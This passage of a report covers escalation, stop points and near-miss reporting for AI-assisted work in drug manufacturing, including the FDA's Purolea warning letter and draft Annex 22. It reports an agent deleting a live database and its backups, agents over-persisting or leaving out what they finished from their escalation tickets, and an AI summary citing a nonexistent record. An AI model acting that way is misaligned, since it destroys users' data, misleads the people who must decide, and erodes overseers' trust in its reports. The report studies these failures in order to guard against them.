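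If work proceeds with the result labelled as unverified, the sender still has to pursue an answer and share it with everyone who received the labelled version.

With AI agents, a time limit is useful only if the agent has to wait for it. In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. If an agent's default is "held", a technical barrier has to enforce it, because the agent may treat an instruction in the prompt as one request among several.

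### One contact or several

A company can give staff one address for every question or publish a list of specialists. A single address is easier to remember under pressure. The person who answers it also sees every question, and may notice that three departments have reported missing records on the same morning. But that person can rarely answer everything, so most questions need forwarding, and all of them have to wait if that person is ill.

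Specialists give better answers faster, provided the question reaches the right one. If a misdirected question loses four hours and a central contact takes 30 minutes to sort and forward each question, the central contact saves time only when staff would otherwise misdirect more than one question in eight. They might do so in a company with 20 sites and frequent reorganisations, but probably not in a small firm where everyone knows the engineer.

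The two arrangements also work well together. Limitations and tool faults can go to a central address, because staff find it hardest to know where to send them and they benefit most from having someone who can spot patterns across reports. Context questions can go straight to whoever set the task, whom the sender already knows. Requests for a hold and reports of pressure should have direct routes, because a 30-minute wait for sorting could be too long for a hold, and as few people as possible should handle a report of pressure.

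### The fields of the report

The recipient has to be able to act without repeating the sender's work. Seven fields are enough for this.

| Field | What it contains | An entry too vague to use |
|---|---|---|
| What is blocked | The step that can't go on, and what depends on it | "Problem with the AI summary" |
| Evidence | What the sender saw, in the original wording, with the time and place | "Records seem to be missing" |
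| What was tried | Each attempt and its result | "Searched everywhere" |
| What is finished and verified | The completed work, the check behind it, and what remains | "The rest is fine" |
| What is asked | A decision or action that the recipient can grant or refuse | "Please advise" |
| By when | The latest useful time for an answer, and the default after it | "As soon as possible" |
| Restart condition | An observable fact that must be true before work continues | "When this is sorted out" |

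The report should separate evidence from explanation. "No record opens under this number" is an observation, while "The model made up the record" is one of several possible explanations. A manager who reads that explanation as fact may never ask the archivist to look for the record. Listing the searches already tried keeps the recipient from suggesting one that has failed.

A third person should be able to check a restart condition without asking the sender. Chen and colleagues print a ticket that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote to get permission to change the files in a folder. The ticket's restart condition was that the agent's user account could write to the folder and the files in it, which an administrator can confirm in seconds.

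The condition must also be possible to meet. If the analyst writes "when the record is open on my screen" and the record never existed, the work never resumes. She needs a condition that covers both outcomes, such as the archivist either opening the record or confirming that the company never issued the number. She also needs to set a time when the recipient will decide based on whatever is known by then.

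### What AI agents leave out of their reports

In ImpasseBench, the test in which an escalation tool sharply reduced over-persistence, agents submitted 3,150 tickets about obstacles that needed outside help. Chen and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate the tickets for completeness and got valid ratings for 3,149. The model rated 74.1% of these as sufficient for a recipient to act on at once and 25.9% as partial, meaning that the recipient would first have to ask for an important clarification. It rated none as useless.

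Nearly all the tickets fully described the obstacle (99.7%), the help requested (all but one ticket) and the condition for resuming (99.6%). But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had verified. Of the 815 partial tickets, 793 had this gap. An engineer who receives a ticket with this gap knows which permission to grant but not whether the repair is not yet begun, half done, or complete but untested.

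The form may be partly responsible for tickets that don't fully describe the agent's progress. Its seven fields cover the category of problem, a summary, the evidence, the attempts made, the reason outside help is needed, the action requested and the condition for resuming. None covers what the agent has finished. Chen and colleagues recommend that such forms prompt for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status. The form can't be the whole explanation, though, because Terra described its progress fully in 86.6% of its tickets and Kimi K2.5 in only 36.9%, using the same fields.

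A model that escalates often does not necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of blocked runs, and 52.7% of its rated tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7%, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient. Multiplying the two rates gives a usable ticket in about 43% of Kimi's blocked runs and 17% of Qwen's. A recipient who saw only the tickets would prefer Qwen's, but the company would hear about far fewer of its problems with Qwen.

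These ratings need some caution because nobody has measured whether human readers would agree with them. The model that rated the tickets had also written some of them. It wasn't told which tickets were its own, but it rated them highest, at 92.1% sufficient, and a preference for its own style may have contributed. It was also given only the task and the ticket, so a complete ticket could still be false. Chen and colleagues ran a second check against the record of each run, but left its accuracy scores out of the results because an audit had found that some checks treated a command that worked before the connection failed as proof that the connection was still up.

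A smaller experiment did check whether tickets were true. In it, the monitor gave Qwen3-Coder 30B a reminder and a ticket already filled in with the error messages and attempted commands. An escalation met the stricter standard only if the agent needed help, the errors it quoted had occurred and the attempts it listed matched its actions. None of the 83 escalations without the monitor met this standard, compared with 108 of the 217 with it. All 59 of the monitored escalations that followed a lost connection failed, and the monitor issued no reminder for that fault. Although the reminder may explain part of the difference, it makes sense for an office form to copy search terms, times and error messages from the archive's log, so that the analyst writes only what the software can't supply.

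### Evidence from hospital hand-overs

Hospitals have tested structured reports between people on a large scale. At the end of a shift, residents (doctors in specialist training) hand their patients over to colleagues. The I-PASS programme gives this conversation and the accompanying document a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the information.

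*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a study of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers tracked errors at each hospital for six months before the programme and for the same six calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. A nurse searched records and incident reports for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

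Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, as expected if better communication caused the improvement. The structure did not noticeably slow the doctors down. Spoken hand-overs took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

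The study had no control group, and The Hospitalist (2015) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't establish that the programme caused the fall in errors. Errors declined significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and medication errors did not change. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results don't show what a form would achieve by itself.

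Later studies have had mixed results. *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (ACP Hospitalist, 2022) describes a programme with 2,735 residents. Major harmful events related to hand-overs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year, but the residents reported these events themselves, and only 58.6% of the surveys came back. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine elements of the hand-over were better after 18 months, but found no significant difference in readmissions. Complete reports are therefore easier to achieve than better outcomes, at least in a study of that size.

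Sustaining the habit is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, it is less clear whether experienced doctors keep using the method.

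Hospital hand-overs happen every day between people with similar training, whereas escalations are irregular and often cross departments, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an office would gain. The receiver's restatement may be even more useful in an escalation, because a manager and an analyst are more likely to misunderstand each other than two doctors on the same ward. The restatement takes under a minute. Tickets in ImpasseBench had no equivalent, because the run ended when the agent submitted its ticket.

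### The analyst's report

The analyst's shift ends at 18:00. At 15:50 she sends this report to the duty manager, then phones to say she has sent it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is blocked | The statement of cause for batch T-118, and the batch decision due at 18:00. The AI summary blames a worn seal on mixer 4 and cites deviation record 2291. I can't find that record. |
| Evidence | The archive returns "no results" for 2291. The maintenance log shows that the seal passed an inspection four months ago and has no entry for it since. |
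| What was tried | Searched for 2291 twice, and once in the old number format: nothing. Opened another record as a test: it opened at once. Requested access to the restricted archive: automatic reply, archivist back at 08:00 tomorrow. |
| What is finished and verified | Description of the failed test, checked against the laboratory record. I opened three other records that the summary cites, and it describes them correctly. Not finished: the batch history. Not checked: the rest of the summary. |
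| What is asked | Extend the hold on T-118 past 18:00, and order an inspection of the seal when mixer 4 is free this evening. |
| By when | 17:00, so that the mechanic can plan the inspection. If I have no answer by then, T-118 stays on hold and I call your deputy. |
| Restart condition | A mechanic has recorded the condition of the seal, an engineer has stated whether it could have caused this failure, and the archivist has either opened 2291 or confirmed that we never issued it. If any of these is missing at noon tomorrow, you decide how to continue. |

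She doesn't say in the report that the model invented the record or that the seal is sound, because she doesn't know whether either is true. She attaches the full summary separately for anyone who needs it.

### The answer and the release

The duty manager calls back at 16:20 and repeats the problem in his own words. He thinks the seal is worn and only the paperwork is missing. She tells him that nobody has inspected the seal since the batch failed. If he hadn't repeated the problem, he might have seen no need for a mechanic.

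He extends the hold until noon and orders the inspection. He also holds the batch now running in Mixer 4, which she hadn't asked for, because a worn seal may have affected that batch too. She had no authority to do this and couldn't see the production schedule. While she waits, she writes the batch history.

The mechanic inspects the seal at 19:40 and finds it intact, with no sign that anyone has replaced it since the failure. At 08:30 the archivist confirms that the company never issued a record 2291. An engineer then states that a seal in this condition could not have caused the failed test. At 09:15 the manager lifts the stop, and the analyst can resume looking for the cause.

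The restart condition is now met. It required only that the question be settled, and it has been, although the facts show that the summary was wrong. Lifting the stop on her work doesn't release the batch. The manager clears the second batch of suspicion about the seal, but he keeps T-118 on hold because its cause is still unknown and sets a new date to decide on its release.

The investigation file contains the report as she sent it, the manager's answer with his name and the time, and the findings of the mechanic, the engineer and the archivist. It also contains the original AI summary, her instructions to the model and the model's version, because a new run might produce different text. The file records who lifted the stop, on what evidence, and what changed in the draft as a result. She deletes the sentence about the seal and tells the colleague who received the earlier version.

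The entry also adds one followed-up case to the company's figures on summaries that cite missing records. The archivist's answer makes the invented source a near miss, which she reports separately to the system owner. She includes the false record number and the archivist's confirmation, and asks whether other users have received summaries that cite records nobody can find.

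## Stopping rules in regulated quality systems

The analyst's file would look familiar to a drug inspector because drug manufacturers already have procedures for recording departures from the rules, holding batches, investigating failures and deciding on release. Manufacturers can use all of these procedures when they stop an AI-assisted result. A separate procedure for AI would create two files for one batch, and perhaps leave two people who each believe they can release it.

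In the United States, these duties come from part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers good manufacturing practice for finished drugs. Under section 211.22, the quality unit approves or rejects every drug product, and every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also has the authority to review production records to make sure that they contain no errors or that any errors have been fully investigated.

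Section 211.100 requires written production procedures designed to ensure that a drug has the quality its maker claims. The departments concerned draft and approve the procedures, and the quality unit must also approve them. Staff must follow them and must record and justify any deviation.

Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review a batch's production and control records before release. The company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failure to meet a specification, even if the batch has already left the site. The investigation must cover other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, and its written record must include conclusions and follow-up. The duty manager applied the same principle when he held the second batch from mixer 4.

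None of these sections mentions AI, and the duties are the same whoever or whatever drafted a document.

| Existing procedure | Its use in an AI-related stop | In the batch case |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation record | Records that someone departed from a written procedure | The failed test already has one; the false record number may not need another |
| Hold | Keeps the batch or document out of use | T-118, and the second batch until the seal is cleared |
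| Investigation | Treats the AI's proposal as a lead and looks for independent evidence | The mechanic, the engineer and the archivist each report a finding |
| Corrective action | Changes a procedure or tool so that the problem doesn't return | The summary tool has to link every record it cites |
| Release decision | Accepts or rejects the batch on evidence the quality unit can open | T-118 waits for a new date |

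An AI error is not automatically a deviation. If the factory's procedure lets an investigator cite an earlier record only after opening it, the analyst followed the procedure, because she looked for the record before using it. A colleague who copied the number into a final report without opening the record would have deviated. In a factory without such a rule, neither would have deviated, and the error might leave no trace in the quality system. Stop points therefore belong in approved procedures. The wording doesn't have to mention AI, since a colleague's memory of an old record can also be wrong.

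Section 211.192 also doesn't require every investigation to name a cause. "Cause not established" is an acceptable conclusion if the investigation was thorough, although an inspector may well question one that ended early. Finding a convincing cause wouldn't make T-118 fit for sale either. Section 211.165 requires the company to reject a batch that fails its specifications, unless it can reprocess it. The quality unit could release T-118 without reprocessing only if the investigation showed that the failed test result was wrong.

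### The Purolea letter

The FDA applied these rules to AI-drafted documents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April. The recipient made homeopathic drugs at a factory in Livonia, Michigan, which investigators had inspected in October 2025.

The company told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the templates for making and checking each batch. The FDA said that the company had to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so violated section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for procedures and specifications.

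The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its processes, which means collecting evidence that they reliably make a product that meets its specifications. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output. The FDA cited this as an example of overreliance on AI.

Most of the letter describes failures that the FDA didn't attribute to an AI system. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released its drugs without testing them for microbes. It didn't adequately test its ingredients, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It also sold products for shingles and genital herpes without the approval that new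 drugs need. The quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

The letter is good evidence that the FDA will treat unreviewed AI documents as a violation. It is much weaker evidence of how AI affects a working quality system, because this company barely had one. The published version doesn't identify the agent, describe the company's instructions to it, or give an example of a false statement in the documents. The claim that the agent didn't mention validation comes from the company.

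The company had stopped production by the time of the letter. The FDA told it to give notice before restarting, and recommended that a qualified consultant audit the whole operation and confirm that the corrections had worked. It also asked how the company would verify the drugs still on sale and within their expiry dates, which the production stop did not affect.

### Catching an omission

A reviewer could have checked every sentence of Purolea's procedures, found them all correct, and still missed the problem, because checking for completeness requires a separate list of what the procedures should contain. The analyst could search for record 2291 because the number was in the summary, but a reviewer has nothing to look up when a requirement is missing.

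Reading the regulation may not be enough either. Section 211.100 doesn't use the word "validation". The FDA derives the duty to validate from the section's requirement for procedures designed to ensure quality, so the reviewer has to know how the agency interprets the text. A company without that knowledge needs to escalate the question to someone who has it, such as a consultant, before it makes anything for sale.

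Asking the agent what it left out may produce useful leads, but a reply of "nothing" is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because whatever caused the original omission could also cause the agent to overlook it when asked. The list to check against has to come from the regulations, the FDA's guidance and someone who knows both.

Two stop points could have caught the missing validation:

1. No procedure, specification or master record takes effect until a qualified person in the quality unit has compared it with a list of requirements prepared without the AI system.
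2. No batch leaves the site until the quality unit has opened an approved validation report for the process that made it.

The first would have caught the gap earlier, before the company spent money on production, but only if the list was complete. The second is narrower and harder to get wrong, because even a clerk who couldn't judge the report could see that it was missing from the file.

Whoever wrote the second stop point would still have needed to know about validation. A company that released drugs without reviewing batch records might have ignored both stop points unless its stock system blocked the shipment.

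### Draft Annex 22

European regulators have proposed more detailed rules for AI in drug manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), would add them to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S brings together medicines inspectorates from inside and outside Europe.

The draft covers AI models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It accepts only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications." In non-critical work, qualified staff must make sure the output suits its purpose.

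The phrase "direct impact" is open to interpretation. A summary for an internal discussion of recurring faults is presumably non-critical. A summary that proposes the cause of a failed batch affects the release decision through the analyst's report, so a company could call its impact indirect. The distinction matters less with the factory's stop point, because nobody can use the proposed cause until someone has opened the record behind it.

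For the models it permits, the draft requires a company to describe the intended use in detail, including rare inputs and known limitations, and to set acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured the error rate of the people now doing the work, so they have no figure to compare the model's with.

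During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. In use, it should have a threshold so that it predicts only when suitable. If the score is very low, the draft asks companies to consider having the model return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer. Drapeau describes the thresholds as forcing this flag, but the draft does not require it.

Suppose a camera system sorts tablets into "accept" and "reject" at 20,000 an hour, and its score falls below the threshold for 0.2% of them. Forty tablets an hour then go to an inspector. Raising the threshold would send more. The flagged tablets must also be physically separated, for example into a tray, or they will continue down the line with the others.

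### Less testing, more review

When a model only advises a human operator and the company has tested it less, clause 3.3 of the draft requires the company to describe the operator's responsibility and to monitor the operator's training and consistency as in any other manual process. Clause 10.5 requires records of the review. It may also require someone to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

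A company can do less testing if it can show that its reviewers are reliable. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari considers this the harder option, because most teams have more experience testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Planting known errors is one way to measure reviewers' consistency.

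Drapeau wants companies to approve a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task. If the supplier updates the model, the evidence about the reviewer may be out of date, because the new version may make different mistakes. He compares this with trial runs in sterile drug manufacturing, where operators work with a nutrient liquid instead of the product. Poor technique can cause a run to fail even when nothing is wrong with the room, so the trial has to test the people and the process together.

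A reviewer who checks every output can still miss an error that shows only across many of them. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared results by site, it found that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low risk. The model was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model scored events lower when they lacked familiar words such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk.

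If 10% of a typical site's deviations are high risk, the chance of seeing none among 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A reviewer who sees 30 "medium" ratings in a row should therefore ask why, even if each rating is plausible on its own.

To address this problem, the draft suggests testing the model separately on subgroups such as sites, and requires regular checks that new inputs still resemble those the company tested. Bhandari's client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on. This stop point is based on the tool's limits, so it applies even if a reviewer notices nothing odd in a single result.

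### Why "undecided" is hard for a language model

A tablet classifier assigns each tablet a label from a short list and gives that label a score. The company can test the score on tablets that experts have already sorted. If the score is well calibrated, the company can use it to set a threshold.

A language model builds its answer from small pieces of text, and its internal probabilities describe which piece is likely to come next. A high probability for "2291" after the words "deviation record" means that the number fits the text, whether or not the record exists. A low probability can also mislead. "The seal was worn" and "there was wear on the seal" make the same claim, so the model may split its probability between them without being uncertain about the seal. Drapeau objects that an "undecided" flag only works if a system can reliably detect gaps in its own knowledge, which is the ability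 in question.

Longer summaries are more likely to contain an error. If a summary makes 50 claims, each 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole summary is right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A flag on the whole document would apply to many summaries with only one small mistake, and the reader wouldn't know where to look for it.

Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve this, because in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' exam tests, models' stated confidence was too high for a threshold to work well.

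It helps to narrow the task. A company could have the model choose from ten fixed causes, then compare its scores with the outcomes of past investigations. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, names the Brier score as a key metric in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. If a model states a probability of 95% every time but is right only 70% of the time, it scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If it stated 70% instead, it would score 0.21 with the same answers.

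The flag can also come from outside the model. Software could look up every record number in a summary and return "undecided" if the archive has no match. This check would have stopped the analyst's summary before she read it, without relying on the model to assess its own reliability. It wouldn't have caught a real record that described the wrong mixer, so someone would still have to open the records that matter.

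Drapeau thinks two other parts of the draft fit language models badly. The company has to prove that nobody used its test data to train the model, but it usually can't inspect what a supplier trained on. It also has to control changes to the model, but a supplier that hosts the model may update it without notice. A contract can require notice of updates, and using a fixed version makes unexpected changes less likely, but neither shows whether the model was trained on the test data.

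### The annex's status

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Bhandari, so European manufacturers had no final wording to follow. The consultation ran from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments in notes of a February 2026 meeting and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year.

The date has since become less certain. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2026 for handing the European Commission a final text, a step before publication. EMA's June minutes (2026) put publication in early 2027.

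The ban on generative AI may also change. Many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred a risk-based approach, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert advice on possible safeguards. The workshop's questions, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included how to ensure timely escalation when a safeguard fails or detects uncertainty, whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards, and whether the effort of making generative AI safe could become disproportionate.

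These questions show that the agency is reconsidering the exclusion, but it may still keep it. A manufacturer that keeps language models out of critical decisions now will comply on this point whatever the agency decides, while one that builds a release process around a language model is relying on a change that regulators have not yet made.

### Does the quality unit have to clear every output?

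In the Purolea letter, the FDA also said that if the company resumed production and used AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised person from the quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The instruction was addressed to one company with serious violations, and a warning letter doesn't create a new regulation. But Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later said more generally that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it.

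In *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026), lawyers at Epstein Becker Green object that this review requirement directly affects how much efficiency AI can offer and does not specify how much review is enough. They argue that companies would have a reason to build better tools if the required depth of review fell as a tool's tested reliability rose. Without a clear standard, quality staff who may be held responsible for a violation have little reason to review less.

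How much of the gain disappears depends on the task. Suppose a procedure takes eight hours to write and two to review. An AI system drafts it in half an hour, but the reviewer needs five hours because no human author can explain the choices in it. The total still falls from 10 hours to 5.5. The law requires no extra approval for the AI draft, because the quality unit must already approve every such procedure.

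The objection is stronger for the analyst's summary. Reading all 40 records would take her two days, or 16 hours, so the AI has saved her no time if she must read them all to clear the summary. If she opens only the four records the conclusion depends on, at 24 minutes each, the check takes about an hour and a half. But she can't tell from those four whether a relevant record among the other 36 was left out. Opening six of the 36 at random would take nearly two and a half hours more, and if one relevant record had been missed, she would have only a one in six chance of finding it.

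The risk-based reply is to clear every output that people act on, but to vary the depth of the check. Drapeau notes that the FDA's own draft guidance of January 2025 takes a similar line, with a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. A company could set out the depth like this:

| AI output | What has to happen before anyone acts on it |
|---|---|
| Notes and search results | Nothing while they remain leads; a person opens the source before citing it |
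| Procedures, specifications and master records | The quality unit compares them with an independent list of requirements and approves them |
| A summary or proposed cause that feeds a batch decision | A qualified reviewer opens every source the decision rests on and gets independent evidence of the cause |
| Thousands of classifications by a fixed, well-tested model | The quality unit approves the model and its limits; people check undecided cases and a regular sample |

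The last row conflicts with a literal reading of the FDA's statement, because nobody clears each classification. But that reading would be hard to reconcile with how factories already work. Section 211.68 allows automatic and electronic equipment if the company checks it under a written programme. Nobody signs for each tablet that a machine accepts. The letter also concerned an agent that wrote documents, which a person can reasonably read one by one.

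For documents and recommendations, the FDA's rule is sound if clearance means that a named, competent person takes responsibility before anyone acts. Giving every output the same full check would overload the reviewers. But the lawyers are right that the FDA hasn't said how thorough a review must be. Until it does, a company that reviews some outputs lightly needs test results that justify the lighter review and a written procedure that an inspector can compare with its records.

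Epstein Becker Green suggests that the FDA could also run a voluntary programme to assess AI tools. Manufacturers would not each have to repeat the same tests, but a factory would still have to show that the tool works on the factory's own records.

### Duties to suspend use and notify

The EU's AI Act, which applies to many industries, can legally require an organisation to stop using an AI system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system in its work, called a deployer, must monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority.

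After a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, the deployer has to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it and within 10 if someone has died. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes on the reporting duty.

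Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) lists the latest start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I.

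Most AI tools in a drug factory will probably fall outside these duties. Annex I includes the EU's medical-device regulations, as Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes, but not its medicines legislation. Annex III doesn't list summarising deviation records either. It could cover systems that score employees' performance, so a factory that uses AI to rate its reviewers should check whether the duties apply.

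Even where the AI Act applies and a system is suspended, someone still has to find the batches and documents that relied on its earlier results and put them on hold.

Medical-device makers would stop and escalate an unverifiable AI-assisted result through their procedure for nonconforming product, meaning product that fails a requirement. The international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA incorporated into its device rules in February 2026, requires a company to identify such product and prevent anyone from using or delivering it by mistake. The company can then correct it, keep it from its intended use, or accept it under a "concession", which needs a written justification, approval and compliance with the law. Part 211 of the FDA's drug manufacturing rules offers no such concession for a batch that fails its specifications.

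An unconfirmed AI result doesn't by itself make a device or a batch nonconforming. If an AI system checked the welds on 500 pacemaker cases and turns out to be unreliable, all 500 may be sound. The company has to hold them because it no longer knows whether they are, but it can release the good ones after an independent inspection of the welds.

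## Near misses, and when to suspend the tool itself

The analyst could carry on once she had deleted the sentence about the seal. She reported the near miss to the system owner for the benefit of other users, because the same fault may affect their summaries and each user sees only their own errors.

The crash of TWA Flight 514 shows what can happen when a warning from a near miss stays within one organization. On 1 December 1974, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other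 airlines.

Near-miss reports and live questions need separate channels. A live question blocks a piece of work, so it goes to someone who can decide about that work before the deadline. Near-miss reports go to someone who sees reports from every user and can change the tool or switch it off. No work is waiting on them, so an answer within a week is usually soon enough. Sending them to the duty manager would lengthen the queue for questions that can't wait, and a live question in the near-miss log might go unread until after the batch decision.

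Some errors need both channels. A wrong batch number in one entry of the summary is a near miss, but it is still unclear whether the other 39 entries are right.

These reports are still needed when monitoring is automatic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

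### Corrections, near misses and incidents

An ordinary correction fixes an error that would have done no harm even if no one had caught it, such as a clumsy sentence in an internal note. If the error could have done harm but didn't, it is a near miss. If it did harm, including a loss of money or stock, it is an incident. An invented reference can be any of these, depending on how far it gets before someone catches it.

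| Where the invented reference turns up | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a list of suggested reading that the author checks before using it | Ordinary correction, added to a tally | Nobody relied on it |
| In a draft, as support for a conclusion | Near miss | The conclusion could have reached a decision |
| In a final report, although the decision would have been the same without it | Near miss and escaped error | Every check failed, and only luck prevented harm |
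| In a final report that led the factory to destroy a good batch | Incident | The factory lost the batch |

This case counts as a near miss even though the analyst looked up record 2291, as she should have, and found that it was missing. A busier colleague might have skipped the search, and the next step was a decision on a batch of medicine. When the class is unclear, it makes sense to report a near miss and let the recipient downgrade it.

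Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether they include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues show that the public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident require actual harm. California's law on the most advanced models mostly requires harm but also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A company that used the OECD's definition in its own procedure would not record near misses.

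Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or several. An internal log can count them both ways. If 12 users each receive a summary with an invented record number, the log should record 12 events for estimating frequency and one cause to fix. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to a precedent in EU rules for IT failures at financial firms, which group incidents that share a root cause.

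### How aviation gets people to report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to discipline most people who reported promptly, but many in aviation were wary of confessing to an agency that could punish them. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which Reynard later directed, opened in April 1976.

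Reports are confidential but not anonymous. The form has a strip with the reporter's name, so an analyst can phone with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify anyone and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) commits the agency not to seek the names and states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA doesn't let the system's analysts also work for the FAA or an airline, to avoid conflicts of interest.

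The FAA also offers two kinds of immunity. It may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to take action against anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
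- The FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years.
- The reporter filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Reynard considers the ban on using reports essential, but thinks a system could succeed without the waiver of penalties. The FAA tightened the waiver in 1979, and he argues that the earlier, broader version would eventually have brought down the programme. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

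Reporters also need to see results, and Reynard warns that most will stop filing if they don't. In his time, each reporter got a receipt, a letter of thanks, blank forms and the latest safety newsletter within days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, because NASA has no authority to do so. After one such notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a ground marking that was hard to see in bad weather.

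The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be useful. Reynard writes that some looked trivial until analysts read them with others and found an important common cause.

These numbers show that people are willing to use the system. They can't show how many accidents it has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable.

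A company can copy the main features of ASRS on a small scale. Someone who doesn't appraise the staff can keep the log, remove names after asking any follow-up questions, and tell the people who report near misses what has changed. Management can promise not to punish honest mistakes reported within ten days. The log can't replace a deviation record or any other required report, and the FAA says the same about ASRS.

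### What report counts can't show

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports fell 39% in 2020 because the pandemic grounded many aircraft and fewer people had anything to report, not because flying became that much safer. NASA described the later rise as a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flights or more errors could also explain the rise.

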